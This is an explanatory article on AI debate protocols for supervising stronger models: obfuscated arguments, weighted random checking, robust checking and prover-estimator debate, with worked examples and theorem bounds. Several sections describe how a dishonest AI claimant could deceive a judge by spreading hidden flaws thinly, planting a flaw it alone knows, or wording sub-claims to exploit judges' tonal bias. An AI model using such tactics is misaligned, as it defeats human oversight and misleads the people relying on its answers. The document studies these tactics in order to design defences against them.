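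*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to catch a claimant that pretends it can solve its sub-problems. In the factoring debate, the challenger chooses two primes and multiplies them. It then asks a copy of the claimant that has not seen the debate which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy answers that none do, the challenger can use the primes it chose to prove the copy wrong.

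This works only if the challenger can produce problems whose answers it knows and that look just like those in the debate. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution. A reader pointed out that the copy could also answer "I don't know". That would count against the claimant only if the test problem were known to be about as hard as the real one, and the researchers had found no useful way to define that similarity.

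Barnes suggested in 2025 that a better protocol might instead test whether, if an argument contained a flaw, the debaters would know which branch to look in. They would know for the proof that the primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to spot a false lemma, but they wouldn't for the intervals. A protocol that could tell these cases apart would let a judge accept some honest arguments that are both long and fragile.

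### How often it happens

In the physics debates, the problem arose even though nobody had designed the questions to produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters in some settings will probably end up using obfuscated arguments. The evidence is limited, however. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes has since said that the general recipe may not work for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in those experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

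*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued over difficult questions about science fiction stories. They had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Only 4 percent of those debates, or about one, were hard for even an attentive judge to follow.

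Reading comprehension probably makes obfuscation difficult. A false claim about a story will often conflict with some passage in it, and the opponent can quote that passage. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. Judges could also question the debaters, and nobody had to follow a recursive structure. The physics debaters had no text they could quote to settle a dispute. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

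There are some theoretical reasons to expect the problem to be rare. An obfuscated argument must spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, and one reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that this is often hard. For example, a system that learned a language only by reading it might be unable to defend a false translation for long without contradicting itself.

The reply was that weaker forms are probably common. A claimant asked to find the best option of some kind may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, a challenger with more computing time can win by finding the better option. Factoring is unusual because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is so wide.

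Experiments with language models have done little to settle the matter. According to Buhl and colleagues, most use the same set of reading-comprehension questions and very little recursion. Irving, replying to Barnes in 2025, said that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is rare.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate, where the challenger states probabilities. The models did not learn to play well. In the smallest model, the challenger's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the claimant's behaviour hardly changed with training. In a sample debate from a larger model, the claimant's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow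 and did not build a test with hidden flaws, so their results show a failure of training but provide little evidence about obfuscation.

The uncertainty matters to any developer that wants to rely on debate. Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and one of the key assumptions in this one is that the debate protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. They compare the protocol with a hypothetical process, far too large to run, in which the debaters expand every branch and a judge rules on each one. That process would expose an obfuscated argument as false, but a debate that follows a single branch might not.

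They rely on prover-estimator debate to close this gap, which adds the assumption that small errors in the sub-claims will not change the conclusion. They did not yet know how to support that assumption, and they list as open questions whether it holds in practice and whether obfuscated arguments appear as the theory predicts. In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* still listed obfuscated arguments among the issues that such a safety case has to make assumptions about.

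## Drawing the claim at random

A challenger that can't tell which step of an argument is false can still pick one at random. If a share *δ* of the steps are false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *δ*, and *k* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *δ*)^*k*.

The length of the argument doesn't appear in this formula. If 5 percent of the steps are false, 59 checks find at least one of them 95 percent of the time, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. A judge who wants to be 95 percent sure of finding an error needs about 3/*δ* checks.

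A dishonest claimant will try to keep *δ* small. If one step in a million is false, the rule requires three million checks, which is more work than reading the whole argument once. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, cites the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, which hide a single error among sound steps. Random checks are therefore useful only when a false conclusion has to rest on many false statements. Computer scientists have found a way to rewrite mathematical proofs so that this is always the case. Debate theorists have instead had to limit the kinds of argument a claimant may use.

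### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A reader can check a probabilistically checkable proof by looking at a few of its bits, chosen at random. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora imagines a mathematician whose proof fills several thousand pages. A computer can rewrite the proof in this format without making it much longer. A reader who examines 300 bits will always accept a correct proof, and will accept a false one with a probability of about 2^−100.

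It wouldn't be enough to copy each line of the proof many times. A dishonest author also writes the new version, and can leave out the copies of the faulty line. The rewriting relies on error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy channels. One simple code replaces a message with a table that has an entry for every possible selection of the message's bits. The entry is 1 if the selection contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. These are the tables for two three-bit messages:

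| Message | No bits | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1st and 2nd | 1st and 3rd | 2nd and 3rd | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The messages differ in one bit, but their tables differ in four of eight entries. For messages of any length, two different messages of the same length have tables that differ in exactly half of their entries, so changing one bit changes entries throughout the table.

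The reader must also check that the author has supplied a genuine table and not an arbitrary string of bits. To do so, the reader picks two selections at random, adds their entries (counting 1 + 1 as 0), and compares the result with the entry for the two selections combined. In a genuine table these always match. If a table differs from every genuine one in at least a share *δ* of its entries, it fails the test with probability at least *δ*/2. Reading three bits therefore gives the reader some evidence about the whole table. A full construction needs further tests to show that the encoded message is a valid proof.

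This code is too long to use on a whole proof, because a message of *n* bits has 2^*n* selections. More compact codes exist, though researchers took time to make the proofs short. Sudan describes one design that lets a checker find an error with a probability of almost one half by reading only three bits, but estimates that it might turn a proof of length *n* into one of length *n* to the power of a million. By 2009, other designs had reduced the length to *n* multiplied by a power of log *n*.

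All of this requires a proof in a formal language, in which a computer can apply the rules that lead from one step to the next. Suppose instead that an argument rests on 1,000 human judgements about whether the clauses of a contract are fair. The claimant lists the answer it says a person would give for each clause, and encodes the list as a table so that any change to the list would alter half of the table. The encoding can't show that the list is right. If the claimant has listed clause 417 as fair and a person would call it unfair, the table still correctly encodes the list and passes every test. The judge can discover the error only by asking a person about clause 417.

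Complexity theorists model human judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Chen and colleagues show that asking the black box one question is enough to check a claimant's answers if the box computes a polynomial of low degree. The claimant must also supply its questions and answers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so checking one random point would almost certainly expose a wrong set of answers. To use this method on human judgement, the judge would have to ask people meaningless questions that correspond to points between the real ones, such as whether something a third of the way from clause 417 to clause 418 is fair.

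### Weighting the draw

When an argument rests on human judgement, random checks therefore work only if the argument itself can tolerate some errors. The protocol of Li and colleagues makes this a condition of the debate. Before it begins, the parties agree on a combining rule, on the number of levels *d*, and on a limit for the sensitivity of each step. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant breaks its claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. It loses if the labels don't lead to its answer under the combining rule.
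2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity of this step. The claimant loses if it is above the limit.
3. The challenger draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The claimant must now defend its label for that sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 1.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. The claimant wins if the person agrees with its label.

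To calculate the sensitivity, the challenger considers every overturning set, which is a set of labels that would reverse the conclusion if exactly those labels were wrong. It gives each sub-claim *i* a non-negative weight *t_i*, and the weights in every overturning set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible total of all the weights. Finding it is a linear program, a problem of minimizing one sum subject to limits on others.

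The challenger then draws sub-claim *i* with probability *p_i* = *t_i*/Σ*t*, its share of the total weight. If the conclusion is wrong, the claimant's wrong labels form an overturning set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so the draw has a hit rate of at least 1/*ρ*.

In the code release, claim 1 must be true and so must at least two of the three test reports, which are claims 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the claimant labels all four claims true. The smallest overturning sets are claim 1 alone and any two of the test reports, which gives four conditions:

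- *t*1 ≥ 1
- *t*2 + *t*3 ≥ 1
- *t*2 + *t*4 ≥ 1
- *t*3 + *t*4 ≥ 1

Larger overturning sets contain one of these, so they add no new conditions. Adding the last three lines gives 2(*t*2 + *t*3 + *t*4) ≥ 3. The three test reports must therefore have a total weight of at least 1.5, and all four claims together must have at least 2.5. Weights of 1, ½, ½ and ½ satisfy every condition and add up to 2.5, so *ρ* = 2.5. The challenger draws claim 1 with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4, and each test report with probability 0.2.

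Under the weighted draw, the hit rate is 0.4 if only claim 1 is false, and also 0.4 (0.2 + 0.2) if two test reports are false. Under a uniform draw, a dishonest claimant would prefer to be wrong about claim 1, where the hit rate is only 0.25. The weighted draw therefore raises the guaranteed hit rate from 0.25 to 0.4.

No other way of choosing can guarantee a higher hit rate, unless the challenger has some idea of which claims are false. Suppose that only claim 1 is false in 40 percent of unsafe releases, and that exactly two test reports are false in the rest, with each of the three possible pairs accounting for 20 percent. Every claim is then false in 40 percent of cases, so every way of choosing has a hit rate of 0.4. Li and colleagues define sensitivity using the mixture of errors that is hardest to catch, and a standard theorem about linear programs shows that this equals the hit rate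 the challenger's weights guarantee.

The code release involves too few claims for random sampling to save work. The challenger would need six draws to catch a dishonest claimant 95 percent of the time, but the judge could check all four claims instead. Sampling becomes worthwhile when a step has many sub-claims.

### Majorities and chains

In the social science example of Li and colleagues, the combining rule is a majority vote among published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the claimant says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so the claimant must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66.

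The challenger gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Any 17 of them then have a total weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Each draw hits with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. The chance that 11 draws all miss is at most (49/66)^11, which is below 4 percent, so checking 11 papers is enough for 95 percent confidence.

The size of the field makes almost no difference. If there were 990 papers and the claimant said that 660 supported the conclusion, at least 165 of those would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, which gives a hit rate of 1/4. The margin matters much more. If the claimant says that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake overturns the majority. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.

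A chain of reasoning in which every step must be true has the same weakness. With 20 steps, the sensitivity is 20, and if only one step is false, a random draw finds it 5 percent of the time.

| Argument | Fewest false claims that overturn it | Sensitivity (*ρ*) | Guaranteed hit rate | Draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code release, all four claims asserted | 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 6 |
| 66 of 99 papers | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 11 |
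| 55 of 99 papers | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 26 |
| Chain of 20 claims | 1 | 20 | 5% | 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 | 50 | 2% | 149 |

The judge would do better to check every asserted claim once in both the chain (20 checks) and the majority of 50 (50 checks). The protocol lets the parties rule out such steps by setting a low limit on sensitivity. A claimant that relies on 50 papers out of 99 would then lose as soon as the challenger did the calculation, without anyone reading a paper.

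### The cost of each extra level

Most debates have more than one level, and the guarantee for a whole debate follows from the guarantee for a single step. Suppose the claimant defends a wrong label, either for its original answer or for a sub-claim further down.

1. The labels it gives to the new sub-claims must lead to the label it is defending, or it loses at once. Correct labels would have led to the opposite, so at least one of its labels is wrong.
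2. Correcting all the wrong labels would reverse the conclusion. They therefore form an overturning set, and their weights add up to at least 1.
3. The total weight is at most *ρ*, or the claimant loses the sensitivity test. The draw therefore selects a wrong label with probability at least 1/*ρ*.
4. If it does, the claimant is again defending a wrong label, one level further down.

After *d* levels, the claimant has either lost already or, with probability at least 1/*ρ^d*, is defending a wrong label for a statement the judge can check. The proof holds however much computing power the claimant has and however well it plays. A claimant with the right answer always wins, whatever the challenger does, if it can label every sub-claim correctly and find steps that pass the sensitivity test.

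The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so the arguments that defeat a challenger looking for the weakest step don't defeat this one. Each debater's best policy is also the same no matter how the other plays, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger's winning strategy can depend on the claimant's.

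Since an honest claimant wins against any challenger, the rules could also let a challenger that has spotted a false sub-claim choose it. The challenger would then use the random draw only when it doesn't know which sub-claim to choose.

For 95 percent confidence, the debaters need to repeat the debate about 3*ρ^d* times. With three levels, 99 sub-claims at each step and a sensitivity of 4, that is 191 debates. The judge checks one statement in each, compared with 970,299 statements at the bottom of the full tree. The saving is smaller for the code release. If every claim in a six-level tree had four sub-claims and the same combining rule, 730 debates would replace 4,096 checks. With three levels, 46 debates would replace 64 checks.

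The number of debates needed to catch the claimant rises quickly with the depth of the argument, even when the sensitivity of each step is limited. A claimant could divide its chain of 20 claims into four groups of five, which gives a sensitivity of 4 at the first level and 5 at the second. Both steps would pass a limit of 5, but the hit rate for a single false claim is still 1/20. Each split in the formal-logic construction from the last section has a sensitivity of only 2, but ten in a row still require about a thousand debates on average. The parties therefore need to limit the depth of the argument as well. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and keeping down the computation needed to verify them.

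They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking. Their proof covers a checker that sees the whole tree, has an honest challenger's help, and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, some other set of human judgements would reverse the conclusion while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/*ρ^d*, where *m* is the number of questions.

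In the code release's mixture of errors, each claim was false in 40 percent of cases, so one question had at most a 40 percent chance of touching a false claim. If the same mixture occurs again inside each false claim, that limit falls to 16 percent after two levels. Until the checker asks about a false statement, it gets the same answers it would get for a sound argument. To be right 95 percent of the time on both sound and flawed arguments, it needs at least 0.9*ρ^d* questions. The protocol uses 3*ρ^d*, about three times that minimum.

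The result assumes that all the statements at the bottom of the tree are different. If a claimant supported its answer with 20 copies of the same statement, one question would settle them all. The result also counts the challenger's questions together with the judge's. A challenger that can recognise a bad contract clause by itself, as the original debate protocol assumes, already has some information about the answers, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the problem, or might treat human judgement as something other than a black box, though they doubt that anyone could read the "code" that produces a person's judgements.

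### Checking without a challenger

A challenger that only does a calculation and draws a random number doesn't have to be a powerful AI system. For robust answers, Chen and colleagues do without a challenger altogether. They call a computation *ε*-robust if its result survives errors in up to a share *ε* of the human answers. Their most efficient protocol for such computations has three stages:

1. The claimant runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change any entry later without being caught.
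2. The claimant gives a cryptographic proof that the record leads to its result. This part is entirely formal, so a computer can check it quickly without consulting anyone.
3. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and the claimant reveals them. The judge puts the same questions to people and rejects the result if any of their answers differ from the record.

If the share of wrong answers is no more than *ε*, the result is still right. If it is larger, the probability that none of the 2/*ε* random checks finds a wrong answer is at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is always below 1/*e*², or about 14 percent. If the result stays right with 1 percent of answers wrong, the protocol needs 200 checks; with 10 percent, it needs 20. Repeating the protocol lowers the probability of missing the wrong answers further.

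The fingerprint and the cryptographic proof are secure only against a claimant with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against an unlimited one, but these need more exchanges, and they need more questions when some questions depend on the answers to others. This dependence also makes robustness harder to achieve. In a literature review, for example, an early decision about which studies to include determines what the claimant asks about later. One wrong early answer can therefore change many later questions, and the result must still hold when it does.

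Robustness must also hold for every question the procedure might receive. A majority vote among papers qualifies only if the procedure is never applied to a closely divided field. The protocol of Li and colleagues is more flexible because it tests how sensitive the labels are in the actual debate. It also lets the claimant work out its sub-claims as the debate goes on, while the single-debater protocols need a complete description of the computation at the start.

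Any *ε*-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/*ε*, because giving every human answer the same weight is enough to cover all the overturning sets. Weighting helps with arguments such as the code release, where one claim matters more than the rest. A mistake about claim 1 is enough to overturn that argument, so it isn't robust at all when judged by the number of errors it tolerates.

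Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice. One of the questions they leave open is which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

### Whether fragile arguments deserve to lose

Both protocols put fragile arguments at a disadvantage. Li et al. and Chen et al. defend this by arguing that human judgement is unreliable.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose people misjudge 5 percent of claims, independently of one another. If someone checks all 20 steps of a sound chain, the chance that every step passes is only 36 percent. A claimant with 66 papers is much safer, because about three would fail by mistake and it would take 17 to change the result.

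Even the claimant with 66 papers is at risk if a single failed check defeats it. In 11 draws, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one true claim fails. A developer could avoid this by requiring more failures, such as five in 30 draws. An honest claimant would then lose less than 2 percent of the time, and a dishonest one would still lose about 95 percent of the time. This works because an honest claimant fails about 5 percent of its checks and a dishonest one fails about 28 percent. For the chain of 20 steps, the failure rates are 5 percent and just under 10 percent, and telling them apart takes hundreds of draws.

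For a short chain, however, the developer could ask five people about each of the 20 steps and take the majority view, as Chen and colleagues suggest for tasks that are not robust. The majority would be wrong about a given step only about one time in 900, and a sound chain would pass 98 percent of the time. This takes 100 judgements, which may be reasonable for an important decision. A chain of 1,000 steps would take at least 5,000.

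Asking more people protects an honest claimant from occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make a dishonest one easier to catch by sampling. To hide one false step, the claimant might have to misreport only three of the 100 answers, so a random check would find a wrong answer 3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without the extra people. The chain can now survive two wrong answers out of 100, which makes *ε* 2 percent, and the protocol of Chen and colleagues would need 100 checks, as many as there are answers.

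Extra opinions also help little when people tend to make the same mistake. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. If a clause is worded so that most readers misunderstand it, a majority of five people will probably misunderstand it too. Robustness to a small share of errors does not protect against a misunderstanding that affects a large share of the answers.

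Fragility is also a poor guide when the steps are very reliable. A chain of 20 calculations that are each right 99.99 percent of the time is right 99.8 percent of the time, although it has the same sensitivity as a chain of 20 doubtful opinions. A mathematical proof is as fragile as an argument can be, since one bad step ruins it, but people have good reason to trust proofs whose steps a computer has checked. The linear program accounts for how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not for how likely each one is to be wrong.

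A strict limit can make an honest claimant lose. Suppose again that only the third test report on the code release is wrong, so an honest claimant labels claim 4 false. The release needs two correct reports and only two are left, so each of the other three claims is now essential and the sensitivity rises from 2.5 to 3. If the parties had set the limit at 2.5, the honest claimant would lose immediately. A claimant that falsely labelled all four claims true would pass the test and lose only if the challenger drew claim 4, which happens 20 percent of the time. The guarantee for honest claimants applies only when the correct labels are within the limit, so it doesn't cover this case.

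A correct answer can also lose the sensitivity test. If 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claimant can't defend "yes" under a low limit, because one mistake among those 50 would reverse the answer. The same is true of "no" if 49 papers support the claim and 50 don't. In both cases, the sensible verdict is that the evidence is too close to call. A developer training a model on these debates would have to treat such a loss differently from one in which the judge found a false claim, or the model would learn that a correct answer was wrong because the evidence for it was thin.

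## Letting the claimant choose after the opponent states its doubts

The weighted draw doesn't use the challenger's suspicions. A code reviewer often suspects where a change will go wrong without being able to name a bug. In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025; revised July 2026), the challenger, called the "estimator", expresses such suspicions by giving a probability for each sub-claim. The claimant, called the "prover", then picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.

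The claimant chooses which sub-claim to debate, but scores points only by showing that one of the challenger's probabilities is wrong. A dishonest claimant therefore gains little by steering the debate to a true sub-claim that the challenger already thinks is likely to be true. If the challenger says a test report is 95 percent likely to be correct and a person confirms that it is, the claimant gains only 0.05 points.

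### A round of the debate

The claimant first gives its answer, for example that the code release is safe. The challenger gives a probability that the release is safe, and a random draw with those odds comes out as "safe" or "unsafe". The claimant earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The claimant says whether the challenger's latest probability is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
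2. The claimant breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
3. The challenger gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. After each one, a random draw with those odds labels the sub-claim true or false, and the challenger can take the earlier draws into account when it gives the next probability.
4. The combining rule turns these labels into a result, which is 1 if they make the current claim true and 0 if they make it false.
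5. The claimant receives the reward below, and the challenger loses the same amount.
6. The claimant picks one sub-claim for the next round, which starts from the challenger's probability for it.

The reward in round *k* is

*r_k* = *r^k* × direction × (result − earlier probability)

where the direction is the claimant's +1, 0 or −1 from step 1. The rounds count down from *d* to 0, and *r* is 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the limit on sensitivity that the parties also set for the weighted draw.

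The formula penalises a challenger that contradicts itself. Suppose the challenger first gives the release a 50 percent chance of being safe, but its probabilities for the sub-claims then imply 90 percent. A claimant that said "too low" earns 0.4 × *r^k* on average.

In round 0, a person judges the claim directly, and their verdict replaces the result. The evidence comes from a copy of the claimant that has not seen the debate, so the claimant can't tailor it to the branch it has chosen.

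### Why the last round counts most

Suppose the release is safe and all four of the claimant's sub-claims are true. The sensitivity of this argument is 2.5, so *r* is 0.4. If a person judges the sub-claims directly, *d* is 1 and the starting reward is *r*², or 0.16. If the challenger honestly gives the release a 100 percent chance of being safe, the claimant receives only 0.16.

Suppose the challenger instead says 50 percent, which cuts the starting reward to 0.08 on average. It must then give probabilities for the sub-claims that fit this doubt. It could say there is a 20 percent chance that only claim 1 is false and, for each of the three pairs of test reports, a 10 percent chance that only that pair is false. These add up to 50 percent, so the claimant gains nothing on average from the consistency check in round 1. But under these probabilities, each sub-claim has an 80 percent chance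 of being true. The challenger has turned a 50-point error about the release into a 20-point error about each sub-claim.

The claimant picks any one of these sub-claims and says that 80 percent is too low. A person confirms the sub-claim, and the claimant receives 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. The claimant's average total is 0.28, so the lie leaves the challenger 0.12 worse off.

With a sensitivity of 2.5, an error can shrink by at most a factor of 2.5 from one level to the next, so the challenger can't spread it any more thinly. The stakes grow by the same factor, which cancels the benefit of delay. If the challenger had admitted in round 1 that all four sub-claims were true, the claimant would have received 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 at that point instead. If the starting reward and both rounds had equal stakes of 1, the claimant would have lost 0.5 from the lie and regained only 0.2.

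### When neither side can find the flaw

Now suppose the claimant offers an obfuscated argument with four sub-claims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which one. The challenger gives the conclusion a probability of 0, so the claimant gets no starting reward.

The challenger gives each of the four sub-claims a 1/4 chance of being the false one, so it gives the first a 75 percent chance of being true. If the draw labels the first true, the challenger gives the second 67 percent. If the draw keeps labeling sub-claims true, the challenger gives the third 50 percent and the fourth 0. Once the draw labels one false, the challenger gives the rest 100 percent. Exactly one sub-claim is therefore labeled false every time, which matches the challenger's probability of 0 for the conclusion. Four independent probabilities of 75 percent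 would not match, because they imply a 32 percent chance that all four sub-claims are true.

The claimant has to pick a sub-claim without knowing where the flaw is. Each sub-claim has an overall probability of 75 percent of being true. If the claimant says this is too low, it gains 0.25 when the sub-claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false. Its average gain is therefore zero, and it is also zero if the claimant says "too high".

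If the claimant splits the chosen sub-claim into four in the same way before a person judges it, each new statement has a 1/16 chance of containing the flaw, so the challenger gives each a 15/16 probability of being true. The claimant's usual gain falls from 1/4 to 1/16, and its average gain is still zero. Under the original protocol, the claimant would win 15 out of 16 debates with the same argument.

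In most of these debates, the judge's single check confirms a true statement. The check finds a false statement no more often than chance, and a claimant that knows which branch is sound can ensure it never finds one. The judge therefore learns little from any one debate. The protocol discourages lying because dishonest claimants score lower on average over many debates.

Letting the claimant choose works only if the claimant doesn't know more than the challenger. A claimant that had planted the flaw could pick the false sub-claim, say that 75 percent is too high, and gain 0.75. Honesty would have earned it 1/16 (0.0625), because the sensitivity of four claims that must all be true is 4. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the challenger should be able to see the claimant's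 reasoning or context. If the claimant is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to find arguments that the challenger can't defend against.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem says that honesty earns a minimum reward. Suppose the claimant can answer every sub-claim it offers, except on a share *γ* of questions, and that its arguments stay within the sensitivity limit, again except on a share *γ*. It then has an honest strategy that, on at least 1 − 2*γ* of questions, gives

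E[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

where *V* is the claimant's total score and E[*V*] is its average over the random draws. This holds whatever the challenger does and however much computing power it has.

The soundness theorem limits what a dishonest claimant can earn. For every claimant strategy, there is a challenger strategy that gives

E[*V*] < P(right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where the average is now over questions as well, P(right) is the share of questions the claimant answers correctly, and *η* is a margin that the challenger can shrink by doing more computation. The theorem doesn't require the claimant's argument to be stable or its sub-claims to be solvable, so it also covers obfuscated arguments.

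In a three-level argument with the sensitivity of the code release, *ρ*^(*d*+1) is 2.5^4, or about 39. An honest claimant averages at least 0.026 points. A claimant that is right 80 percent of the time averages less than 0.021 plus *η*, so *η* has to be smaller than about 0.005 to guarantee that the honest claimant scores higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if *η* is 1 percent of the honest reward, and training brings both debaters similarly close to their best play, the claimant gets fewer than 5 percent of questions wrong. Their result also assumes that nearly all the questions have arguments that meet the conditions for completeness.

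A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether training has worked by comparing the claimant's average score with the honest minimum. The comparison is informative only if the challenger is playing close to its best, because a weak challenger would also let a dishonest claimant score well.

To prove soundness, they construct the challenger's probabilities step by step. With four sub-claims there are 16 combinations of true and false, and the challenger starts by treating them all as equally likely. It then looks for a test, using the claimant's own abilities, that can tell labels drawn from its probabilities apart from the correct labels. If it finds one, it adjusts the probabilities and looks again. It stops when every test *f* satisfies

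|E[*f*(correct labels)] − E[*f*(drawn labels)]| < *δ*

where *δ* is a small tolerance. The claimant can then do little better than guess which way the probabilities are wrong, because any reliable way of guessing would itself be such a test.

The number of adjustments depends on *δ* and on the number of combinations, not on how hard the sub-claims are. But each adjustment requires the correct labels, which nobody in the debate has. So the proof shows that a good challenger of limited size exists, but it still has to be found through training.

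### The challenger's costs

The proof bounds the size of this challenger by a constant multiple of

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/*η*²

where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step and *n* is the length of the question. Size here means the number of gates in a circuit, and any gate may consult the claimant.

The factor is exponential because the challenger must represent a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 published papers in the social science example. A claimant with that much evidence would have to arrange it in a deeper tree with a few sub-claims at each step, and each extra level divides the guaranteed reward by *ρ* again.

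The margin *η* also affects the bound. It has to be smaller than the honest reward, which introduces a factor of at least *ρ*^(2*d*+2), or about 1,500 for the three-level code release.

The bound is a worst case, so a trained model might do well with much less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading the challenger's estimates from the probabilities a language model assigns to answers such as "true" and "false", or asking it the same question several times. Neither method requires listing every combination, but the proof doesn't cover a challenger that uses either one.

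### Correct arguments that still lose

A challenger can defeat a correct argument by spreading its doubt over many sub-claims. Suppose a claimant offers a proof with 20 steps, all of them true, in a debate that allows a sensitivity of 2.5. The challenger says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. It therefore gives each step a 95 percent chance of being true. The claimant gets no starting reward and gains only 0.05 when a person confirms a step. Against an honest challenger, the claimant would have received 0.16.

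The developer could raise the limit to 20, the sensitivity of this proof. The starting reward then falls to 1/400, or 0.0025, so the claimant's gain of 0.05 far outweighs its loss. But the guaranteed reward for honesty is also only 0.0025 points, in a game whose last round can be worth a whole point. With three levels of such steps, the guaranteed reward would be 1/160,000 of a point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this problem reduces the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. Buhl and colleagues make the same point in their safety case, where a question without a stable argument gets no answer rather than a false one.

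Barnes praised the proofs but wrote in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because the long honest arguments still lose along with the obfuscated ones. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, thought the result should reassure people who, unlike Barnes, had believed that obfuscation would also let wrong answers win.

The 2025 version set an even stricter condition, requiring that if the probability for every sub-claim is slightly wrong, the resulting error in the larger claim is smaller than those errors. Barnes noted that this rules out any argument in which errors build up, including a proof that depends on every step.

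The original condition also did not cover errors that occur together. Suppose a conclusion follows if at least two of three claims hold, and all three are in fact true. If the challenger gives each claim an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the conclusion has only a 2.8 percent chance of being false. But the challenger could instead say there is a 10 percent chance that all three are false together. Each claim would still have a 90 percent chance of being true, but the conclusion would now have a 10 percent chance of being false. The revised definition covers such errors and allows the error in the larger claim to be up to *ρ* times the largest error in a sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that *ρ* is the same quantity as the sensitivity in the weighted draw.

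A claimant can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and taking the majority. John von Neumann used this method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. For a code change, the claimant could run more tests, so that the judgement of whether the code works doesn't depend on any single test.

Safety then depends on whether the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If the three test reports in the code release all come from one machine with faulty settings, they can all be wrong. A challenger that treats them as independent will be too confident that the release is safe.

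Biased judges are a related problem, because the claimant both writes the sub-claims and picks the one that a person will judge. Charlie Steiner, another reader of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, imagined people who tend to believe claims with a positive tone and disbelieve those with a negative one. A claimant could word its sub-claims so that these people's judgements contradict each other. The challenger would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, and said it could make the answers wrong even if people judged every branch of the argument.

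### Compared with the weighted draw

The weighted draw and prover-estimator debate accept the same class of arguments but differ in what they guarantee about a single answer. Suppose one in four releases contains a hidden fault, and neither debater can tell which ones do. The claimant says that every release is safe, and the challenger gives each one a 75 percent chance of being safe. The claimant earns the starting reward 75 percent of the time, which is fair on average because its claim is true of 75 percent of releases. But it is just as likely to earn the reward for a faulty release as for a sound one.

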